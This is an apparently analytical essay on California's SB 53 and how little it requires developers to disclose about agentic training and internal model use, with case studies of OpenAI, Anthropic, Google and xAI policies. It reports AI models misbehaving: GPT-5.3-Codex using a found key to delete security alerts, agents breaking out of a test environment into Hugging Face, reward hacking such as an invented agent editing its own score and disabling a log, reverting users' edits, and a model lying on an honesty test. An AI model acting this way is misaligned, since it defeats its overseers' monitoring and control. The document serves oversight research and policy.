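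The second and third subjects have no such limit, because risks from development fall within the definition of catastrophic risk. A company could commit to testing a model at intervals during agentic training and stopping if the model began to defeat its monitors. This promise would be enforceable because, as Singer and Phillips-Robins explain, the law lets the company choose its standards and methods but requires it to follow what it has written. That requirement also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep promises about training vague or leave them out.

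A company may withdraw a commitment it made in its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A reader could compare versions to see whether the company had dropped a commitment to test during training.

### Whether a new round of agentic training requires a new report

A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is for the third party to help develop or evaluate it. A developer can therefore give an unfinished agent to an outside testing firm, or use it internally for a year, without having to publish a report.

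SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", so each large developer explains how it decides under the sixth subject of its framework. It might use an amount of computing, a gain on its risk tests, or some looser judgement. SB 1047 would have set a numerical threshold for a related purpose, with fine-tuning above a certain scale creating a new covered model.

In the invented example, the second round of agentic training takes the model over the threshold. This is the developer's first frontier model, so it almost certainly owes a report when it releases the new version. Suppose it then adds a third round of 2 × 10^25 operations, this time on office work, and releases the result under the same product name. Whether it must report again depends on its own rule. If the rule refers to gains on tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the model's scores have not changed, the developer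 may conclude that no report is due, even though the model can now work unsupervised for much longer.

Arguably, any serious round of reinforcement learning should qualify, because the clause on computing power lists reinforcement learning alongside "other material modifications", which implies that it is one. But that clause is about counting operations, and a modification might be material without being substantial. The European law has a similar problem. Erben and colleagues list when a modified model becomes a new one among that law's unsolved questions, and add that frequent updates make it harder to answer.

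Even when a new round of training triggers a report, the developer does not have to give that training as the reason. It can publish the release date and the new test results without saying what changed.

### What a transparency report must contain

Every frontier developer must publish some of the required contents, and only large ones must publish the rest. The right-hand column shows the most that each item would ordinarily reveal about agentic training if the developer wrote only what the law requires.

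| Required content | Who must include it | Likely evidence of agentic training |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's website and a way for people to contact it | All frontier developers | None |
| The model's release date, languages and types of output | All frontier developers | None |
| Intended uses | All frontier developers | A weak hint, if the uses include long unsupervised tasks |
| General restrictions or conditions on use | All frontier developers | A weak hint, for the same reason |
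| Summary of the catastrophic risk assessments done under the framework | Large frontier developers | Which autonomous abilities the developer tested |
| Summary of the results | Large frontier developers | Reported autonomous abilities (grade 3) |
| Summary of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved | Large frontier developers | Usually none |
| Summary of other steps taken under the framework | Large frontier developers | Possibly more, if the framework contains promises about training |

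A smaller frontier developer could meet its duty by publishing a page with two web links, a date, a list of languages, "text" as the type of output, a sentence about business use and a link to its terms of service. A large developer must write more, but the law requires only summaries of its risk assessments and sets no minimum length.

No item requires developers to publish their training methods, describe their environments or rewards, or say how much computing they used. The last row of the table is the most promising source of evidence about training. If a company chooses to commit in its framework to checking for reward hacking during training, its summary of the steps it took to follow the framework should mention those checks, which could count as grade 2 evidence.

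A developer may publish the required information inside a larger document, such as a system card, the long report that AI companies often release with a new model. The law also encourages, but does not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. System cards sometimes describe training, so the document a company uses to comply with SB 53 may include a paragraph about reinforcement learning. SB 53 does not require that paragraph, so the company could omit it from the next system card.

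### Redactions

A developer may redact the documents it publishes under SB 53 where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

A developer will seldom need to redact its training recipe, even though recipes are obvious candidates for trade secrecy, because no item requires publishing one. It can leave the recipe out, and the duties to explain and retain redactions apply only to text that it wrote and then removed. Readers might learn more from a redaction. If a large developer blacked out two paragraphs of its risk assessment and explained that they described the tasks on which it had trained the model, the explanation would be better evidence of agentic training than many complete reports.

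SB 53 does not give officials a general right to inspect the retained text, but in a lawsuit over a false report, the Attorney General could presumably ask a court to order the company to produce it. Without the five-year rule, the company might have deleted that evidence by then.

### False statements and penalties

No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about its compliance with its own framework. The ban may well cover blog posts and interviews, because it is not limited to the documents that the law requires. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

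Suppose a large developer trains a model on thousands of tasks that involve getting into computer networks. Its safety team then finds that the model can often evade the company's monitoring, and concludes in writing that there is a material risk of a catastrophic cyberattack. The company releases the model with a report stating that its assessments found no such risk. The Attorney General could sue, because the statement is false and concerns catastrophic risk, and the safety team's memo would make it hard for the company to argue that it made the statement in good faith.

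Now suppose the company reports the safety team's findings accurately but does not mention the network tasks or reinforcement learning. Readers learn that the model is dangerous but not how it became so. The company has broken no rule, because the ban applies only to statements and the company made none about training.

A false statement about the training itself is a harder case. If the company wrote that it had never trained the model to act on its own, this would be a lie, but perhaps not one about catastrophic risk. The Attorney General would have a stronger argument if the company had offered the statement as evidence that the model was safe. The word "misleading" also helps the Attorney General a little, because a company that volunteers an account of its training but leaves out the part that worried its safety team may give a false impression of the risk.

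A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident, or does not comply with its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, but a customer, rival company or research group that suspects a false report can complain to the Attorney General.

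SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must still publish the short report and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no fine for violating either requirement.

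## What developers published under SB 53 in 2026

Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) dates the company's Frontier Compliance Framework to 19 December 2025. OpenAI (2026) announced a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. Both companies kept their existing safety policies as separate documents.

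OpenAI's framework and its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding agent, provide the most direct evidence of what developers published about agentic training. Two documents from one company can't establish what the reports on later models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 contain. For Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, the evidence comes mainly from the companies' own descriptions of their policies and from critics and researchers.

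### OpenAI's framework for SB 53

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* identifies itself as the company's frontier AI framework under SB 53. It also serves as a public summary of the safety document that OpenAI maintains under the European Union's code of practice. The framework does not mention reinforcement learning.

| Subject | What the framework provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
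| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | Methods, environments and rewards |
| Autonomy | Three tiers of loss-of-control risk | Numerical limits for the tiers |
| Automated AI research | A mention of self-improvement as a source of loss of control | A separate threshold |
| Models still in training | Risk assessment "may" take place during development | Whether it must, and when |
| Modified models | Lighter tests may follow the release of an updated model | What counts as "substantially modified" |

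The tiers for loss of control come closest to describing an agent. A tier 1 model reliably completes multi-step tasks but falls short of human experts. A tier 2 model does long, complex work about as well as an expert and can evade several kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it acts). A tier 3 model surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and hides its behaviour so well that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

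If OpenAI placed a model in tier 2, readers would learn that the model could work unsupervised for a long time, but that is only grade 3 evidence.

OpenAI's framework applies to models it has deployed externally and, "in some cases", to models it uses internally, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. A coding agent halfway through reinforcement learning may fit neither description. The framework allows OpenAI to assess a model at any point in its life, but a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI will assess an agent at this stage.

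OpenAI's most specific rule on modified models says that it will update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, for example because the model's abilities have changed materially "through further post-training". But this rule covers only models subject to the EU's AI Act. For California, the framework should explain what counts as a substantial modification. The closest passage says that OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have changed. Readers can't tell from this whether another round of agentic training would lead to a new report.

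In the security chapter of its framework, OpenAI lists protections against insiders, including running models in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with restricted access to outside networks by default. This may matter more for training than anything in the chapter on risk. If it covers training and testing as well as ordinary use, it is a public commitment about the environments in which OpenAI's agents act. Less than two months later, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The words "by default" leave room for exceptions, so the breach doesn't in itself prove that OpenAI failed to follow its framework.

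### Binding and voluntary promises

Anthropic describes its Frontier Compliance Framework as covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. The framework sorts models into tiers for these risks and explains how the company mitigates them, protects model weights, and handles incidents. Anthropic's summary does not mention training methods.

Anthropic's older policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, remains voluntary and leaves regulatory requirements that exceed or differ from it to separate documents. In a list of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic says the policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development in fields such as AI itself. In the same list, Anthropic says the legal framework assesses sabotage and loss of control, but does not list automated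 research separately. The threshold most relevant to long autonomous work therefore seems to belong to the voluntary policy.

Brittney Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged breaches of them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, she argues that Anthropic wrote a much less detailed framework to comply with the law and kept its detailed promises elsewhere, where they are not legally binding. She says the legal framework defines tiers of risk but does not attach binding mitigations to them. OpenAI has a similar arrangement. When it announced its legal framework, it said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond legal requirements.

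A reasonable argument for keeping a voluntary policy separate from the SB 53 framework is that binding promises encourage caution, while a voluntary policy lets a company describe more ambitious practices and revise them as it learns. The disadvantage is that a promise to watch for reward hacking during agentic training might not be enforceable as part of the framework if it appeared only in the voluntary policy. However, SB 53's ban on false statements may well cover the voluntary policy too.

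In February 2026 Anthropic removed the central commitment of its voluntary policy, which was to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. In an explanation quoted by Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result.

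The same pressure could affect any company's reports of autonomous ability. If crossing a threshold is burdensome, the company has a motive to conclude that its model hasn't crossed it. A report that a model can work alone for a long time therefore deserves more weight than a report that it can't.

### Which models the policies of Google and xAI cover

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists twelve companies' published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They include Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Gallagher describes disputes over whether two of these policies applied to particular models.

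On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its policy, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further safety evaluations before the launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

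Her inference is plausible, but the scores can't confirm it, because a large gain could come from further reinforcement learning or from giving the same model more computing time for each answer. The cause matters more under SB 53 than under Google's wording. A company that says it has only changed how an old model runs can argue that SB 53 doesn't require a new transparency report, whereas under Google's wording any material increase in performance should lead to new evaluations.

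In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a policy against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts as an agent. This is a good objection, because a coding agent can run commands and change files, while a chatbot that lies still needs a person to act on what it says. If xAI's explanation were accepted for a framework under SB 53, a company could exempt the models with the most agentic training from its own limits.

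### What the GPT-5.3-Codex system card says about training

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and advertised it for long tasks involving research, tool use and complex execution. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) plainly describes agentic reinforcement learning in a section on accidental data destruction.

OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits a user had made during a rollout. Suppose an agent is repairing the calendar program from the earlier example, and its user changes another line in the same file. The agent finds a change it did not make, treats it as a mistake, and restores the old version, erasing the user's work.

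To prevent this, OpenAI added a simulated user to the training environment. This user made conflicting edits while GPT-5.3-Codex worked, and OpenAI rewarded the model if it did not revert them. OpenAI also changed the instructions in its command-line product so that the model would ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing. It then built a new evaluation to check whether the model preserved users' changes.

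This is grade 1 evidence, because OpenAI says the rollouts took place during reinforcement learning and the model was working in an environment that changed around it. It also includes the details that define grade 2: part of an environment, a reward, and the behaviour the reward was meant to correct. But the account covers only one reward. In the card, OpenAI does not say how it combined that reward with any reward for finishing the task, how many tasks the model trained on, how long they lasted, or how much of the computing went to reinforcement learning.

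The rest of the card is mostly about abilities and safeguards. The table below sorts its main statements by grade and by what SB 53 requires, on the assumption that GPT-5.3-Codex exceeds the law's computing threshold. (The card gives no figure for computing.)

| Statement in the card | Grade | Required by SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a simulated user, and a reward for leaving the user's edits alone | 1 | No |
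| Success in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks | 3 | A summary of the results, yes; the detail, no |
| The model found a key in a log and used it to delete security alerts | 3 | Probably not at this level of detail |
| Outside organisations tested the model | 3, where the card gives their results | The extent of their involvement, yes; most of their findings, no |
| OpenAI has no evidence that the model has the long-range autonomy needed for sabotage or escape | 3, as a denial | Perhaps, as a result of a risk assessment |

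Readers can learn a lot about the model's autonomy from the simulated attacks without learning about its training. OpenAI gave the model 16 attempts at each of 15 scenarios and counted a scenario as passed if at least one attempt succeeded. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80% of the scenarios, and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, passed 53%. In one scenario, the model set off so many alarms that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log, used it to get into the alarm system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI had not intended this route. After OpenAI closed the gap, the model kept trying similar methods without success.

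That resembles the reward hacking that developers worry about in training, but it happened in a test of a finished model. It shows that the model looks for routes its testers overlooked, though not whether agentic training had rewarded this.

Outside testers provided more grade 3 evidence. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of analysis. Irregular, a security company, gave the model up to 1,000 turns per challenge and reported an average success rate of 86% on simulated network attacks. The model solved none of the scenarios in a harder, multi-stage set from Irregular.

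The card's most informative passage is about lost user edits, which are nowhere near a catastrophic risk, so SB 53 deserves little credit for it. OpenAI was also already publishing the kind of risk results that the law requires. The card cites OpenAI's cards for other models from April, July, August and November 2025, all published before the law took effect, and describes the cybersecurity tests they reported. The law may make it harder for OpenAI to stop publishing such results.

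It is also unclear whether OpenAI now uses system cards to satisfy the law. OpenAI says in its May 2026 framework that it records its risk assessments in a "Safety and Security Model Report", which it equates with SB 53's transparency report, and that it "also" publishes details in system cards or elsewhere. A later transparency report could therefore comply with the law without containing anything like the February passage on training. OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-6 Astra was vaguer than that passage and does not reach grade 1.

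### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The system card led to the first prominent allegation that a company had broken SB 53. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability under its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the safeguards a model needs as it becomes more dangerous. Fortune (2026) reported at the model's release that, under the framework, OpenAI will not release a model rated High until safeguards are in place.

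*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 10 February that The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of missing safeguards. The group argued that a High cybersecurity rating also called for protection against misalignment, meaning a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its capabilities. It said that OpenAI did not appear to have added these protections before deployment. If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under SB 53, as the group assumed, the omission would have violated the law.

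OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the group had misread an ambiguous passage, and that the extra safeguards were required only when a High rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the judgement.

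The Midas Project read cybersecurity ability alone as enough to require the safeguards, while OpenAI said the model also had to be capable of long autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the passage did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. Encode and the Midas Project both campaign for stricter oversight, but OpenAI's own explanation gives their reading some support. In the system card, OpenAI concedes that the wording "could give the impression" that any internal deployment of a model rated High needs the safeguards, and promises to make the intended meaning clearer in future versions.

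Even if OpenAI's reading was correct, the company still had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The card says OpenAI did not have robust evaluations for this ability and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests command-line work. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out the ability, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work.

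OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but it applied the High safeguards because it could not rule this out. It also had no robust way to rule out long-range autonomy, but in that case it treated the lack of evidence as sufficient. The card describes the model's performance in the simulated attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". This does not contradict OpenAI's conclusion, because a model can improve at long tasks without becoming able to sabotage its developer's research or copy itself to another computer. But OpenAI had not published a threshold that would let outsiders judge how much autonomy was too much.

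Some of the evidence favoured OpenAI. GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none of Irregular's harder scenarios, and OpenAI judged that it fell short of a capable mid-career research engineer. The company had also been monitoring its internal coding agents for five months, and said the results suggested that the model had a low propensity for misalignment. But the monitoring checked the agents' work only afterwards, and OpenAI acknowledged in the card that this gave less protection than a full safeguards report on internal deployment would require. If the Midas Project's reading was right, that admission would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that it had met the requirement anyway.

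California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling or penalty is known to have followed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of companies' safety policies, had warned that it was legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the apparent breach was embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company can write its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

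The episode produced a public statement about an agent's abilities, partly because of SB 53. OpenAI had published its note about the ambiguous wording with the system card, before Nolan's report, so the public accusation did not prompt the note. Its later statement to Nolan, however, answered an allegation under the law. That statement denied one ability and contained nothing about training. If OpenAI had disclosed how long the model's training tasks lasted, outsiders could have better judged whether to expect long-range autonomy. A model rewarded for completing two-day projects would be more likely to have it than one trained on twenty-minute repairs.

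The same dispute might have a different legal outcome today. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, does not tie safeguards against misalignment to a particular cybersecurity rating. OpenAI could argue that this document alone is its framework under SB 53, so departing from the Preparedness Framework is no longer a violation. An opponent could cite the new framework's statement that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". In July, after the Hugging Face breach, Fortune (2026) reported that Calvin and Johnston believed an internal OpenAI model had met the Preparedness Framework's still higher "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

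### How the frameworks compare, and how they change

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria. The scores measure how thorough each policy was at the time, but don't show whether the company followed it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits, and clear rules about who makes decisions. OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers lack numerical thresholds.

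California could still ask developers to disclose more. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state faces in implementing SB 53. Gallagher reports that Dean Ball, by contrast, considers it a strength that the law is not prescriptive, because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards. His argument is persuasive against rules on how to test an agent, since any particular test may soon be out of date. It is less persuasive against requiring companies to say whether they used agentic training, because that would not fix any technical method.

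A framework is useful to outsiders only if they can tell when its commitments change. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected 43 versions of twelve companies' standing safety policies, along with the companies' explanations of their revisions. It traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. It counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result.

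For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn of it. The explanation could announce the change, announce it partially (for instance, by naming the commitment without saying how it had changed), or leave it out. The study then calculated two rates:

strict rate = (changes left out + changes partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = changes left out / all material changes

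Suppose a company makes ten material changes to its framework. Its announcement clearly describes four, refers vaguely to three, and omits three. The strict rate includes both the vague and the omitted changes, so it is (3 + 3) / 10, or 60%. The lenient rate includes only the omitted changes, so it is 3 / 10, or 30%.

Zhu's actual results were close to these invented ones, at 64% on the strict measure and 30% on the lenient one. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies made 70% of weakenings silently, compared with 52% of strengthenings. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions. Anthropic was much more open about its voluntary policy, and has published a marked-up copy showing every change in each revision since version 2.2.

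These figures warrant some caution because an AI system from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, and Anthropic is one of the companies in the study. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually, but no other person coded the material independently. The study also mostly tracks voluntary policies, so its rates do not measure violations of SB 53.

One weakness of SB 53 is that the justification it requires for a material change to a company's framework can leave out individual edits. A company could delete a promise to check for reward hacking during training, explain that it had simplified its framework, and leave readers to find the deletion by comparing the two versions.

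Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework includes an itemised list of changes, which goes further than the law requires. The list covers four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. But according to Zhu, the three earlier versions are no longer available on the portal where Anthropic publishes the framework, so only readers who kept copies can check the list against them.

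## Confidential summaries of risk from internal use, from January 2026

AI companies use their own models before releasing them, and some models never leave the company. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to outsiders, so a separate duty covers models used internally. Section 22757.12(d), reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), requires large frontier developers to summarise for the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) "any assessment" they make of whether their own use of their models could lead to a catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act contains a nearly identical duty.

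Developers can use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it, and then released it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. During this time, an agent may have access to the company's code, its training systems and the tests meant to check the agent's safety.

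### What the state receives

The Act lists four things that a report of a critical safety incident must include: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it was associated with internal use. It has no such list for internal-use summaries. Summaries are due every three months by default, but a company may choose another "reasonable" schedule if it informs Cal OES in writing. The Act doesn't require Cal OES to approve the choice.

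The duty covers "any assessment", so a company must summarise the assessments it has made. How often it makes them depends largely on its own framework, which must cover internal use and the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the framework provided for one such assessment a year, the company could perhaps send one substantial summary and then three notes reporting no new assessment.

Companies submit the summaries through an online portal. Cal OES links to it from its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which invites developers and members of the public to file reports in confidence. Before the portal was ready, Cal OES provided contact details instead, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, an early note for company lawyers.

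Cal OES must restrict access to the summaries to staff with "a specific need to know", and the summaries are exempt from requests under the California Public Records Act. Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers file, but it is not required to review the summaries. Cal OES and the Attorney General also have express permission to send incident reports and employees' disclosures to the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government, but that permission does not cover the summaries. This doesn't clearly forbid Cal OES from showing a summary to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue over a false one, but a cautious official might read the need-to-know rule as a reason not to.

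There are good reasons to keep some of this material secret. Delaney and colleagues point out that details of access controls and monitoring could help a malicious employee, and that a misbehaving AI system might read them. They would put such details in a confidential annex, but they consider reporting on the AI's behaviour more suitable for a public summary. SB 53 keeps that reporting confidential as well.

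There appears to be no public count of the summaries received. A company on the default schedule would have sent three or four by the end of 2026. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents. The report will not cover internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn how many companies filed one.

### Whether training is internal use

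A company might train an agent in a simulated office, where the agent answers invented emails, edits spreadsheets and runs commands. Whether the company must send Cal OES a risk summary at this stage depends on whether the agent is in "internal use", a term the Act does not define.

There are several arguments that training is internal use. The agent runs on the company's computers, and in ordinary speech the company is using it to produce rollouts. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so the Act is meant to address dangers that arise in training, among others. Models can get around oversight during training as well as afterwards. The incident form also gives some support, because its only question about where an incident happened is whether it was associated with internal use. If training is not internal use,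 a company whose agent escaped from a training run would have to answer no, as it would for an accident with a released product.

The opposing argument relies on the same definition, which lists development and use separately, whereas section 22757.12(d) refers only to use. Training produces the model that the company later uses. The framework must also describe a review before the company decides to use a model "extensively internally", and that decision would normally come after training. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) similarly distinguishes internal deployment, in which a system functions, performs tasks and generates value inside the company, from development, in which a tool is not yet operational. An agent that edits invented spreadsheets during training produces nothing of value to the company except its own improvement.

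The duty to send summaries covers only frontier models, and a company could add that its agent might not be one yet. In the invented example given earlier, the model passed the computing threshold of 10^26 operations only halfway through its second round of agentic training.

The narrow reading, on which training is not internal use, is probably better for an agent that works only in simulations, but it is harder to apply where training and use overlap. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that Mythos was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". If employees give real work to an unfinished agent, and the company then trains the agent on its attempts at that work, the same rollouts are both use and training.

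Other models may also help run the training by simulating the user, grading attempts or writing new tasks. These models do useful work for the company, so they are in internal use even if the agent they help train is not. Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged tasks", which include generating training data and evaluating other models. They also cite OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Even on the narrow reading, a summary of the risks from such models could reveal part of a company's agentic training.

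The broad reading would have a limited effect, because a company that does not assess catastrophic risk while training an agent has nothing to summarise. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows assessment during development but does not clearly commit the company to it.

No official guidance settles the question. Cal OES's page quotes the duty without explaining what internal use means. The Department of Technology's annual review of definitions covers "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not this term. A court could decide it if the Attorney General sued a company for failing to send a summary, but the Attorney General would first have to find out about the training. In November 2026 Newsom published recommendations for independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens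 Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These are proposals for new law and don't interpret the existing duty.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the EU's AI Act applies to internal deployment at all. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more specific. Delaney and colleagues explain that its definition of use includes a company's use of its own models, and that companies that sign the code must describe how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

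### An agent that never leaves the company

In an invented example, a company trains an agent from 5 January to 15 February 2026. In the fourth week, the agent learns to edit the file that holds its score. Engineers fix the flaw and continue training. Employees then use the agent for two months and let it change the company's code. In March, the agent switches off a log that was slowing it down. The safety team investigates and concludes that the agent poses little risk of escaping the company's control. On 16 April, the company withdraws the agent because it costs too much to run. The company sends its summaries to Cal OES on the last day of each quarter.

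| Stage | What the public learns | What Cal OES learns | What nobody outside learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 5 January to 15 February | The general commitments in the company's framework | On the narrow reading, nothing; on the broad reading, a summary of any risk assessment from this period | The tasks, the rewards and the edited scores |
| Internal use up to the first summary on 31 March | Nothing new | The company assessed the risk from internal use and found it low | The full assessment and the agent's logs |
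| Internal use from 1 to 16 April | Nothing new | Nothing until 30 June, and then only if there is a new assessment | Any changes to the agent or its permissions after the March assessment |
| Withdrawal on 16 April | Nothing, because no transparency report is due | Possibly a mention in the June summary | The reasons for withdrawing the agent |

On the narrow reading, Cal OES first hears about the agent twelve weeks after training began and six weeks after employees started using it. Cal OES still might not know that the summary concerns a new agent, since the Act doesn't require the company to name the model. If the company had chosen to report every six months, and that schedule counted as reasonable, the first summary would arrive when the agent was no longer in use.

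The edited scores would be grade 2 evidence (a description of environments, rewards or incidents from training), but SB 53 doesn't clearly require the company to tell anyone about them. Like most reward hacking, they would probably not count as a critical safety incident. Releasing the agent in April would have required a transparency report, but the company could have left the scores out of that too.

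### What researchers think the summaries should contain

Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide because, in their view, the law gives developers "significant discretion" over the contents. They propose that companies argue that an internal model is safe by considering its means (whether it could do serious harm without anyone noticing), its motive (whether it is inclined to) and its opportunity (whether the company's controls would let it).

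Much of the evidence they want about means is grade 3, such as scores on long software tasks. But they also want companies to report whether training has made a model's reasoning harder to monitor. For motive, they ask for documented cases of reward hacking, such as code that passes its tests but doesn't work. The invented company's edited scores would belong under motive.

The guide also counts some agentic training as a reason to report. Its examples of models that need a risk report include an existing model "fine-tuned on new RL environments to substantially improve agentic performance". If the change seriously undermines the company's earlier argument that its internal systems are safe, the company should send a full update within 14 days. For the invented agent, that would mean a report around 2 March instead of 31 March. The report would still come only once employees were using the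 agent, because the guide covers internal deployment and not training runs.

Some information of this kind is already public. Delaney and colleagues describe at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their chains of thought, meaning the training signal depended on the reasoning the models wrote. This can teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable but is less useful for monitoring. The incidents affected Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it was uncertain how far the incident had affected the final model's reasoning. This is grade 2 evidence about a model that the company did not plan to release generally, and no part of SB 53 clearly required Anthropic to publish it.

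Charnock and colleagues concentrate on what internal models do. They would ask which tasks the models perform, whether their rollouts usually run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human steering, and how much of the work on the company's training systems a human expert reviews. The answers would show how far a company relies on agents, but would give only indirect evidence of how it trained them. The question most closely related to training is whether an internal model is a fine-tuned or distilled version of a public one.

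They take the companies' objections seriously. Such disclosures could reveal a new pre-training run long before release, and rivals who learned that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research might do the same. They propose that companies publish high-level summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. SB 53 provides less to both the regulator, which gets only the summary, and the public, which gets nothing.

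### Checking the summaries

A more detailed summary would still be the company's own account. Kwon and Casper point out that SB 53 requires summaries but not the underlying test data, and gives the state no independent way to verify the summaries. California doesn't require developers to register, so Cal OES may not know which companies should be filing. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

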